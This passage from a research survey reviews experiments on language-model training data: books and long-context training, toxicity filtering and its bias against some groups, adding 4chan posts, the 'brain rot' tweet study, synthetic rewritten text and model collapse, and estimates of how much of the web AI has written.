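Jia and Nagaraj downloaded the full text of all their test books, including those in the comparison group, from LibGen, which Meta and Anthropic had also downloaded. Some models may therefore have trained on books from both groups, which would make the effect of training on a book look smaller than it is.

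Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects to calling the results a measure of "performance". Other researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training text. A model can remember a character's name without being better at translating, summarising or following instructions. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that their test is narrow. It gives good evidence that training on a book helps a model remember that book, which matters to someone asking about an obscure novel. It can't show that books improve answers on other subjects.

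### Books and long-range coherence

A common argument for training on books is that it helps models keep track of long texts. One of Meta's experts described books as "long but consistent", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that this makes them especially valuable. A model that can process more text at once can respond to longer prompts and use more of the earlier conversation.

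*Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from models trained to handle longer contexts. Books3 was no longer available, so the paper compares results with and without it for two earlier methods, YaRN and CEPE. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) on two kinds of text.

| Method and test text | 4,000 tokens, with Books3 | 4,000 tokens, without | 32,000 tokens, with Books3 | 32,000 tokens, without |
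|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN, old books | 6.15 | 6.83 | 6.32 | 7.14 |
| YaRN, scientific papers | 3.13 | 3.46 | 2.34 | 2.57 |
| CEPE, old books | 6.60 | 6.69 | 6.66 | 6.80 |
| CEPE, scientific papers | 2.86 | 3.03 | 2.34 | 2.51 |

Models did better with Books3 in every comparison, including on scientific papers. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because expert writers produced its well-structured text. If books helped mainly by giving models practice with long texts, leaving them out should reduce performance more as the test text gets longer. For old books, the gap between models trained with and without Books3 is somewhat wider at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000, but for scientific papers it is the same with CEPE and narrower with YaRN. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the quality of the prose.

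Han and colleagues reran CEPE without Books3 using the published code, so other differences in training may also have affected the comparison. They trained their new method on a mix that left out Books3 but still included 4.5% public-domain books. It had a perplexity of 6.59 on old books at 4,000 tokens and 6.72 at 32,000, about as good as CEPE with Books3. A better method can apparently make up for much of the loss from removing Books3.

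The Common Pile models matched comparable models trained on unlicensed text, which is evidence against the claim that unlicensed books are essential. However, they were trained on old books, and most of their tests were short questions. Long reports, court decisions and computer programs can also give a model practice in connecting distant parts of a text, though none of them develops characters or a plot over hundreds of pages.

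None of these experiments tested whether a model stays consistent when it writes something long. A direct test would train two models on equally long documents, with modern books in only one training set, and have readers compare the stories and reports the models write.

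## Experiments that add or remove toxic text and junk posts

Web text contains insults, threats, slurs and pornography, which developers often try to remove before training. Researchers call such text toxic, though in most experiments the label only means that a program gave the text a high score. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene words. Later developers have mostly used classifiers.

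### What a model loses along with toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran what was then the largest published experiment on removing text, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a version of C4 or the Pile that they had changed in one way. They then fine-tuned every model on practice questions and compared it with a model trained on the unchanged corpus.

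The researchers used Perspective to find toxic pages. Perspective is a program from Google's Jigsaw unit, trained on people's ratings of forum comments, that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain profanity, insults, threats or attacks on a group. The researchers discarded pages above a chosen score. They also tested C4's original word list and an inverse filter that discarded the least toxic pages. The table shows how the results on C4 changed relative to the unfiltered corpus.

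| Pages removed | Corpus kept | Toxic text produced | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any word on C4's list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

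The strictest filter halved the amount of toxic text the model wrote, but it also made the model worse at recognising toxic text written by people, which a chatbot needs to do to moderate a forum. The model also did slightly worse on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues say this last loss may come from having less training text. That can't be the whole reason, because a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised the question-answering score by 0.7%.

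Perspective both selected the pages to remove and scored the models' output, so a model that had merely stopped using the words Perspective flags would seem less toxic than it is. The unfiltered C4 model's scores for recognising toxic text differ by up to 1.9 points between two of the paper's tables. A change of 1% or 2% could therefore be chance, but the drop in toxic output is far too large for chance to explain.

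Filtering out the 9% of pages with the lowest quality scores raised the question-answering score by 2.5% but unexpectedly also raised toxic output by 7.3%. One reason may be that high-quality text often contains profanity and sex. Books scored high for quality, yet they had more of both than any other source in the Pile. However, this explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality quarter of C4 also raised toxic output.

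Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Removing Common Crawl, which was 27% of the text, lowered the question-answering score by 4.8%. Removing books, which were only 7%, lowered the score by 2.7% and toxic output by 6.2%. The books result supports including books in English training data better than the Norwegian results do, though it comes from only one model. Removing chat logs, emails and subtitles, about 1% of the text, made almost no difference on average.

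The age of the text also affected performance. The researchers trained models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year of difference between the corpus and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test. The drop was steeper when the test data was newer than the corpus, but models trained on newer text also did worse on old material.

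### Whose writing filters discard

Filtering with a word list ignores what a page is about. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) recount what Dodge and colleagues documented about C4's list in 2021. Such lists also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites Dodge's team as finding that C4's list removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the dialect of many Black Americans. According to Longpre and colleagues, Dodge's team also found little English from countries such as India and Nigeria in the filtered corpus, and recommended against filtering.

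Quality filters can favour some groups without using a word list. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a filter like GPT-3's on American school newspapers. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger, wealthier or urban school. Longpre and colleagues add that its ratings didn't follow factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

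Newer audits compare several filters on the same pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each and looked up the people named in them. They grouped these people by sex and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. For some of the filters, the table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that the filter removed.

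| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier like Dolma's | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which holds for the word list and the toxicity classifier. The two quality filters, however, removed more sentences about men, and far more text than the other two. By these figures, women's share of the mentions would fall from about 21.5% to 21.2% with the word list and rise to nearly 25% with the WebText filter. The word list probably does more harm in practice than these figures suggest, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied it sentence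 by sentence, whereas the makers of C4 removed whole pages.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, with 3.5% for transgender people and 5.7% for cisgender people. Because the rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they show which groups a filter flags more often, but not how much of the web it removes.

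Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One that they would have kept was a remark in a review about an "African-American drag queen". The panel was small. The researchers had also deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary pages may be lower.

These audits show what filters remove, but not how filtering changes the behavior of a model trained on the remaining text. Longpre and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that come closer to measuring this. In these studies, methods of making models less toxic, including data filters, made the models worse at predicting text from under-represented communities.

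### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added toxic text, using posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism and abuse. They trained models with a billion parameters and the design of an early Olmo model. Each model trained on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. The researchers trained two models at each percentage.

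Their reason for expecting a benefit has to do with how models store concepts. A model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its greatest overlap with any other:

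entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here v is a vector of length 1 in a concept's direction. The entanglement is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. With an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 of a step along some unrelated concept, which can damage its answers.

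In a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other patterns. They reasoned that a model trained on little toxic text would also represent toxicity in an entangled way, making it hard to suppress without affecting other concepts.

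The researchers couldn't calculate entanglement in the billion-parameter models, because nobody knows how many concepts such a model has. Instead, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the models' internal numbers. Accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan data, and more of that model's components were especially useful for the task. This result supports the theory only indirectly.

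The researchers then tried four ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the numbers in 30 of a model's components away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. The other methods were a polite instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each method reduces general ability.

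| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
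| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any of the methods, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. After each method was applied to both models, the 4chan model was less toxic. The difference was small after fine-tuning on example conversations, which lowered the 4chan model's toxicity considerably but barely changed the C4 model's score on ToxiGen. The difference was large after preference training, which is more relevant to chatbots because developers often use it.

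Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering reduces its general ability more than the C4 model's. On RTP, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model result in nearly the same toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) and loss (2.85 and 2.88). On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still clearly less toxic at equal loss.

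Adding more 4chan data didn't always help. Toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% 4chan data, while preference training gave similar results at 10% and 15% and worse ones at 20%. Li and colleagues describe 25% as exaggerated and advise developers to experiment to find the right amount for their own models.

General ability hardly changed at any dose. The average over eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%, and MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%. Models this small get many benchmark questions right only by guessing, so the tests could easily miss some loss of ability. The researchers also tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests. Under strong steering, they succeeded with 46% of 200 prompts on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that may be due to chance.

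The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same amount of harmless forum text. 4chan posts are shorter, more informal and more argumentative than C4 text, as well as more toxic, and some of the benefit may come from that variety. The finding that toxic text improves a model's grasp of toxicity is better supported, because Longpre and colleagues reached it independently, using different models and removing toxic text instead of adding it.

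### Can tweets give a model "brain rot"?

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested trivial rather than hateful text. They trained four models already fine-tuned as chatbots on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, repeated three times, then fine-tuned each model again on 5,000 example instructions. The comparison model was not trained on the posts but had the same final fine-tuning.

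The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were short (up to 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 interactions, such as likes and reposts), while control posts were long (over 100 tokens) and had not spread. Under the second, a GPT model sorted posts by content, labeling conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about an ideal lifestyle as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts as controls.

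The table gives results under the first definition for Llama 3 8B, the most affected model. Reasoning is the percentage of correct answers on ARC Challenge, the harder science exam questions, when the model is prompted to think step by step. Long text tests how well the model finds information in about 4,000 tokens. The risk score rises as a model complies with more harmful requests, and the psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about how to behave in everyday situations. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

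| Text for the extra training | Reasoning | Long text | Risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Tweets, 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Tweets, 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| Tweets, 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| Tweets, 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| Tweets, 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | not reported |
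| Cleaned web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 | not reported |

The reasoning score fell steadily from 72.1 to 57.2 as the share of junk rose, which is good evidence that the junk posts did more harm than the control posts. But the model trained without tweets scored 77.2, so a quarter of the full 20-point drop occurred with control posts alone. More than half of the rise in the psychopathy score also occurred with control posts alone, and that score changed erratically, with a lower value at 50% junk than at zero.

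The C4 result further weakens the "brain rot" reading. Training on the same amount of this cleaned web text lowered the reasoning score to 66.6, about as far as random tweets did. More than half of the damage to reasoning therefore appears even when a tuned model trains on ordinary web pages. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that further training causes some loss by itself, but stress that junk causes more. The difference is much clearer on the long-text test, where the model scored 90.3 after C4, 76.4 after random tweets and 71.0 after junk.

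Sorting posts by content produced weaker effects. The reasoning score stayed between 76.6 and 77.6 when 0% to 80% of the posts were junk, and dropped to 67.7 only when all of them were. Training on tweets raised the risk score, but the quality of the tweets made almost no difference. The score was 83.8 with no junk and 84.4 with only junk.

The other three models, all from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, also lost some reasoning ability. The jump in psychopathy scores was largely limited to Llama.

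| Model | Reasoning, no tweets | Reasoning, 0% junk | Reasoning, 100% junk | Psychopathy, no tweets | Psychopathy, 0% junk | Psychopathy, 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

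### Short posts, short answers

Junk posts under the first definition were much shorter than the controls, so the model may simply have learned to be brief. Xing and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and popularity. When they chose posts only by length, training on short posts led to a reasoning score 10.0 points lower than training on long ones. When they chose only by popularity, training on popular posts led to a score 16.6 points lower than training on posts with no interactions. In tests on long texts, length mattered slightly more, with a gap of 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity.

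Length therefore explains only part of the damage, and it isn't clear what else about popular posts explains the rest. Junk posts were angrier, more negative and more self-centred than the controls, but had an equally rich vocabulary and fewer duplicates. The researchers describe such features as possible causes but didn't test them separately.

The junk-trained model's lower reasoning scores seem to come largely from a habit of answering without reasoning first, and to a lesser extent from a loss of ability. GPT-4o mini classified about three quarters of the model's wrong answers as given without any reasoning, compared with 30% for the model trained on posts chosen only for shortness. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step thinking, training on junk lowered the score by only 4.6 points compared with the controls (41.6 against 46.2), a third of the loss when it did.

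### Incomplete repair and missing replications

Xing and colleagues couldn't fully undo the damage with the methods they tried. They increased the final fine-tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. Fine-tuning worked better, but the best repaired models still trailed the model trained without tweets by 17.3 points on reasoning and 9 points on long texts. Reasoning barely recovered, while the long-text score regained more than half of what it had lost.

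The authors take this as a sign of lasting damage, but they chose general-purpose examples and avoided any tailored to the tests. They didn't try worked solutions, which would be the obvious remedy if the model had mostly lost the habit of writing out its reasoning. The amount of repair training was also tiny by commercial standards, at about 6 million tokens, whereas the fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 45 billion.

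No independent team appears to have published a replication. An October 2026 revision of the study adds the comparisons with C4 and random tweets. The researchers also ran the junk experiment on the much larger Llama 3 70B. Its ARC Challenge score without step-by-step prompting fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They report no control group for that model, so further training of any kind may have caused part of the drop.

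The revised version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* also makes more modest claims. The version submitted to a conference in 2025 describes the experiments as designed "to causally isolate data quality". The revised abstract drops that phrase, and the revised title calls the work a pilot study.

### Why dose, stage and later training matter

In the run with the most 4chan text, Li and colleagues used over 5 billion tokens of it, more than 4,000 times as much text as the tweets in the brain rot study. Benchmark scores barely changed, while the tweets visibly damaged Llama. The tests and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but the stage of training is a likely reason for the difference. Li and colleagues mixed the 4chan posts with at least three times as much ordinary text during pretraining, so the model could learn them as one way of writing among many. Llama was trained on the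 tweets after fine-tuning, with no other text included to maintain the habits of a careful assistant.

Even at that late stage, the proportion of junk affected the results. With 20% junk, Llama did about as well as with none, and when the researchers sorted posts by content, one good post in five was enough to protect its reasoning. The size of each adjustment to the parameters also mattered. With adjustments ten times larger than usual, the long-text score fell to 40.3 after training on control tweets and 11.6 after training on junk. With adjustments ten times smaller, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6.

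Later training can reverse the ranking of two corpora. A developer who releases a base model without further training has good reason to filter out toxic text, because the model will reproduce it. But the 4chan results suggest that some toxic text in pretraining may help a chatbot that will go through preference training, at least in small models. Later training can also weaken safeguards. In the brain rot study, training on ordinary pages from C4, which is about as clean as web text gets, raised Llama's risk score from 61.4 to 75.2.

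## Experiments with machine-written text

Language models now write part of the text on which later models train. Developers generate some of it on purpose, as example conversations for fine-tuning and, increasingly, as pretraining text. The rest comes from the web, where people publish chatbot answers and crawlers collect them with everything else. Developers can test the text they generate and discard what doesn't help, but they often can't identify the chatbot answers in crawled text.

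### Rewriting web pages

Much synthetic pretraining text starts as a web page, which a model rewrites as a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, or a Wikipedia-style article. Developers do this because good text is scarce. Quality filters can discard up to 99% of a crawl, including pages with useful but poorly presented information.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tried to make use of web pages that a quality filter would discard. They took pages that had passed some simple cleaning rules and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, work out each page's purpose and write a better version. They used a classifier to pick the top 10% of the new versions, then mixed these with the top 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the rewritten pages came from originals that the filter would have discarded.

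The table gives average scores on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best original pages from a pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |
| Best rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | not reported |
| Best original and rewritten pages | 29.9 | 37.5 | 44.5 |

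The mixture did best at every size, although the 3-billion-parameter model needed 60% original text. With equal parts, it gained only 0.2 points. Models trained only on the best original pages made four passes through them, while those trained on the mixture made two, so less repetition could explain some of the gain. Repetition can't explain all of it, because the mixture also beat the models in the second row, which had twice as much text and made two passes.

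Llama 3.3 has ten times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and the researchers let it fill gaps in a page from its own knowledge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge Llama had learned from its own, far larger corpus. Llama could also have added invented facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that risk, though adding the rewritten pages improved results on their tests of factual accuracy.

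### Format, writer and source pages

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction, the writing model and the source pages separately. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. The table compares formats, with Google's small Gemma 3 1B as the writing model.

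| Form of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a solution | 15.31 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| No rewriting (web pages chosen by the DCLM filter) | 13.77 |
| Guided rewriting, as in *Recycling the Web* | 13.72 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Summary | 13.01 |
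| Textbook-like extracts of facts | 11.81 |

The format of the text mattered most. Questions and worked steps gave better results than the web pages, while plainer rewriting did no better or did worse. Guided rewriting only matched the web pages. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, but the model that wrote their text was 70 times as large, and their comparison models had to train repeatedly on a limited supply of web text. Guided rewriting by a 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.58.

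For the simpler formats, using a model with more than a billion parameters to write the texts mostly wasted computing power. Training on mathematics problems written by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 led to a score of 14.76, lower than with the 1-billion-parameter version. The best training texts came from SmolLM2, a small open model that followed the instructions rather badly. Only 68% of its mathematics texts had complete solutions, compared with 100% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. But 115 of 1,000 Qwen texts began with identical words, while no opening appeared more than three times in SmolLM2's texts. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than following instructions closely. However, SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting tasks, so variety may not fully explain its better results.

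The quality of the pages the tutorials were based on mattered less, as long as the original half of the mixture was good. Tutorials based on poor pages led to a score of 12.99 when mixed with good original pages, but 9.63 when mixed with poor ones.

Part of the benefit probably comes from practice with the format of the tests. The model trained on pages that SmolLM2 had rewritten as tables scored 18.7 points higher than the web-page model on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage. That gain alone raises the average across 12 tests by 1.6 points. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites led the web-page model by an average of 2.8 points across four formats: mathematics problems, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell.

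Loss on ordinary text avoids this problem because it involves no questions. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used it to compare over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds original web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on newly invented textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, which made it easier to beat.

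Kang and colleagues put the best share of rewritten text at about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60% to 80%. The results may differ because the two groups used different measures. Training on exam-like text helps with exams, but a low loss on human writing requires training on human writing.

### Training only on synthetic text

In September 2026, the French company Pleias and several universities described SYNTH, a corpus with no ordinary web text. According to *It's All Training* (2026), its nearly 80 billion tokens are based mainly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about passages from the articles, and a second wrote answers with step-by-step reasoning. For a fifth of the questions, the right response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

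The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two otherwise identical models, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers fine-tuned them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions. The SYNTH model, with no separate fine-tuning, still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than them on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions.

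The comparison favours SYNTH in some ways. Its model was trained on answering questions from start to finish, whereas fine-tuning added only about 0.2% to the computing used for the other two models. Those models scored 24.0% and 25.6% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so they may never have learned to handle such questions. Wikipedia and educational PDFs are also narrower than a good web corpus. When Niklaus and colleagues trained their own models, with different tests and a shorter run, SYNTH scored 10.03 and filtered web pages scored 13.77.

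The result also comes partly from knowledge transferred from larger models. The facts come from Wikipedia, but the researchers trained both writers on examples from a frontier model, one of the strongest available. The question writer was a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the student. These models had already learned how to explain, reason and hedge from enormous corpora. *It's All Training* reports that SYNTH models need 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than comparable models, but that count excludes the tokens used to train the larger models.

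The student's knowledge also depends heavily on the chosen articles. A larger SYNTH model declined to answer questions on about 20% of the topics in its source articles and 67% of other Wikipedia topics. When it did answer on those other topics, 62% of its checkable claims were correct. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7% and was correct 81% of the time.

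### How rare cases disappear

Developers who generate text on purpose can choose good sources and check the results. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied successive generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones without such selection or checking. They call the resulting decline model collapse. It has three causes: a finite sample of text leaves some things out, a network can't represent every pattern exactly, and the training procedure is imperfect.

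The first cause alone can make rare content disappear. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that each name one bird, with 90 common species appearing ten times each and 100 rare species appearing once each. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that a given rare species is missing from the new text is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. Once it is missing, no later model can recover it. The table shows the average outcome if this process repeats.

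| Generation of text | Rare species left | Common species left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 63 | 90 |
| 2 | 47 | 90 |
| 5 | 27 | 86 |
| 10 | 16 | 74 |

The proportions of the remaining species also drift. After ten generations, each rare species that remains appears about six times in the corpus on average, so a model trained on it would treat these species as fairly common. If the process went on long enough, only one species would be left. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, when rare cases vanish, from a late stage, when the output barely resembles the original.

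Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose when the researchers kept none of the original text in the training data, but only slightly when they kept 10% of it.

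The researchers' method of generating text probably sped up the decline. It searches for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out rare cases more often than random sampling does.

### What happens when human text remains

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new web pages don't delete old ones. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. In one version, each generation of synthetic stories replaced the last, and the loss rose steadily. In the other, the researchers added each generation to all the earlier text, and the loss stayed level or fell. When the growing corpus contained only synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so extra text alone didn't prevent the damage.

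They also proved a version of this for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. If each generation replaces the last, errors add up without limit:

error after n generations = n × the error of the first generation

When the text accumulates, each generation has less influence than the one before, and the error it adds shrinks to 1/4 of the first error, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error. In the bird example, keeping the original 1,000 sentences would guarantee at least one mention of every species.

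The experiment with accumulated data is good evidence against the prediction that collapse is inevitable, but weaker evidence that quality will hold up. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment used no human text. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. Rare cases can also become harder to learn as human text becomes a smaller share of the corpus, even if those cases remain in it.

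Later studies appear to disagree about whether partly synthetic corpora harm models. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage in a single round of training with rewritten pages, even when these made up two thirds of the text, although mixtures with invented textbooks did show patterns that the theory predicts. The disagreement is partly over the word "collapse", which can mean that a model stops improving or that it keeps getting worse. The proof also concerns simplified models, and rewritten pages keep much of the variety of their human originals.

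The share of synthetic text seems to matter more than how many models wrote it. In an experiment in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026), using text from several models slightly reduced the damage when all the text was synthetic, but made no difference when half of it was. Changing the training procedure may also help. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a loss function that treats a model's high confidence in a passage as a sign of machine-written text. Models trained with it could tolerate a share of synthetic text more than 2.3 times as large.

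### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of AI-written text on the web differ partly because some count new pages and others count all the pages online. These are the main ones from 2026:

- Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from a marketing agency, covers new English articles.
- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive.
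- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study from the Pew Research Center, sampled English pages from Common Crawl.
- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for detection errors.

| Source | Pages counted | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
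|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | new English articles, mostly AI-written | early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages | August 2026 | 24% |

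The best available estimate is that a third to a half of new pages are machine-written. Both ends of that range depend on pages that may not be typical. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of the pages in its samples had a publication date, and Graphite used only dated pages that their publishers had marked up as articles. The machine-written share of new pages in Graphite's data has been flat since early 2025, but the share of all pages can keep rising as new pages join older ones.

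Every estimate relies on detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of AI writing. They flag some human pages and miss some AI pages. If both error rates are known, a simple correction is possible:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 10% of all pages as AI-written, including 1% of the human-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages depends on how many of them it catches. The share is 12.6% if it catches 72.5% of them, and 25.5% if it catches only 36.3%. Visokay and colleagues measured roughly these detection rates for their main detector, the higher one on English text and the lower one on non-English text. More than half of their non-English pages were in languages they could not test the detector on, so their estimate of 17% for non-English pages is much less certain than their estimate for English.

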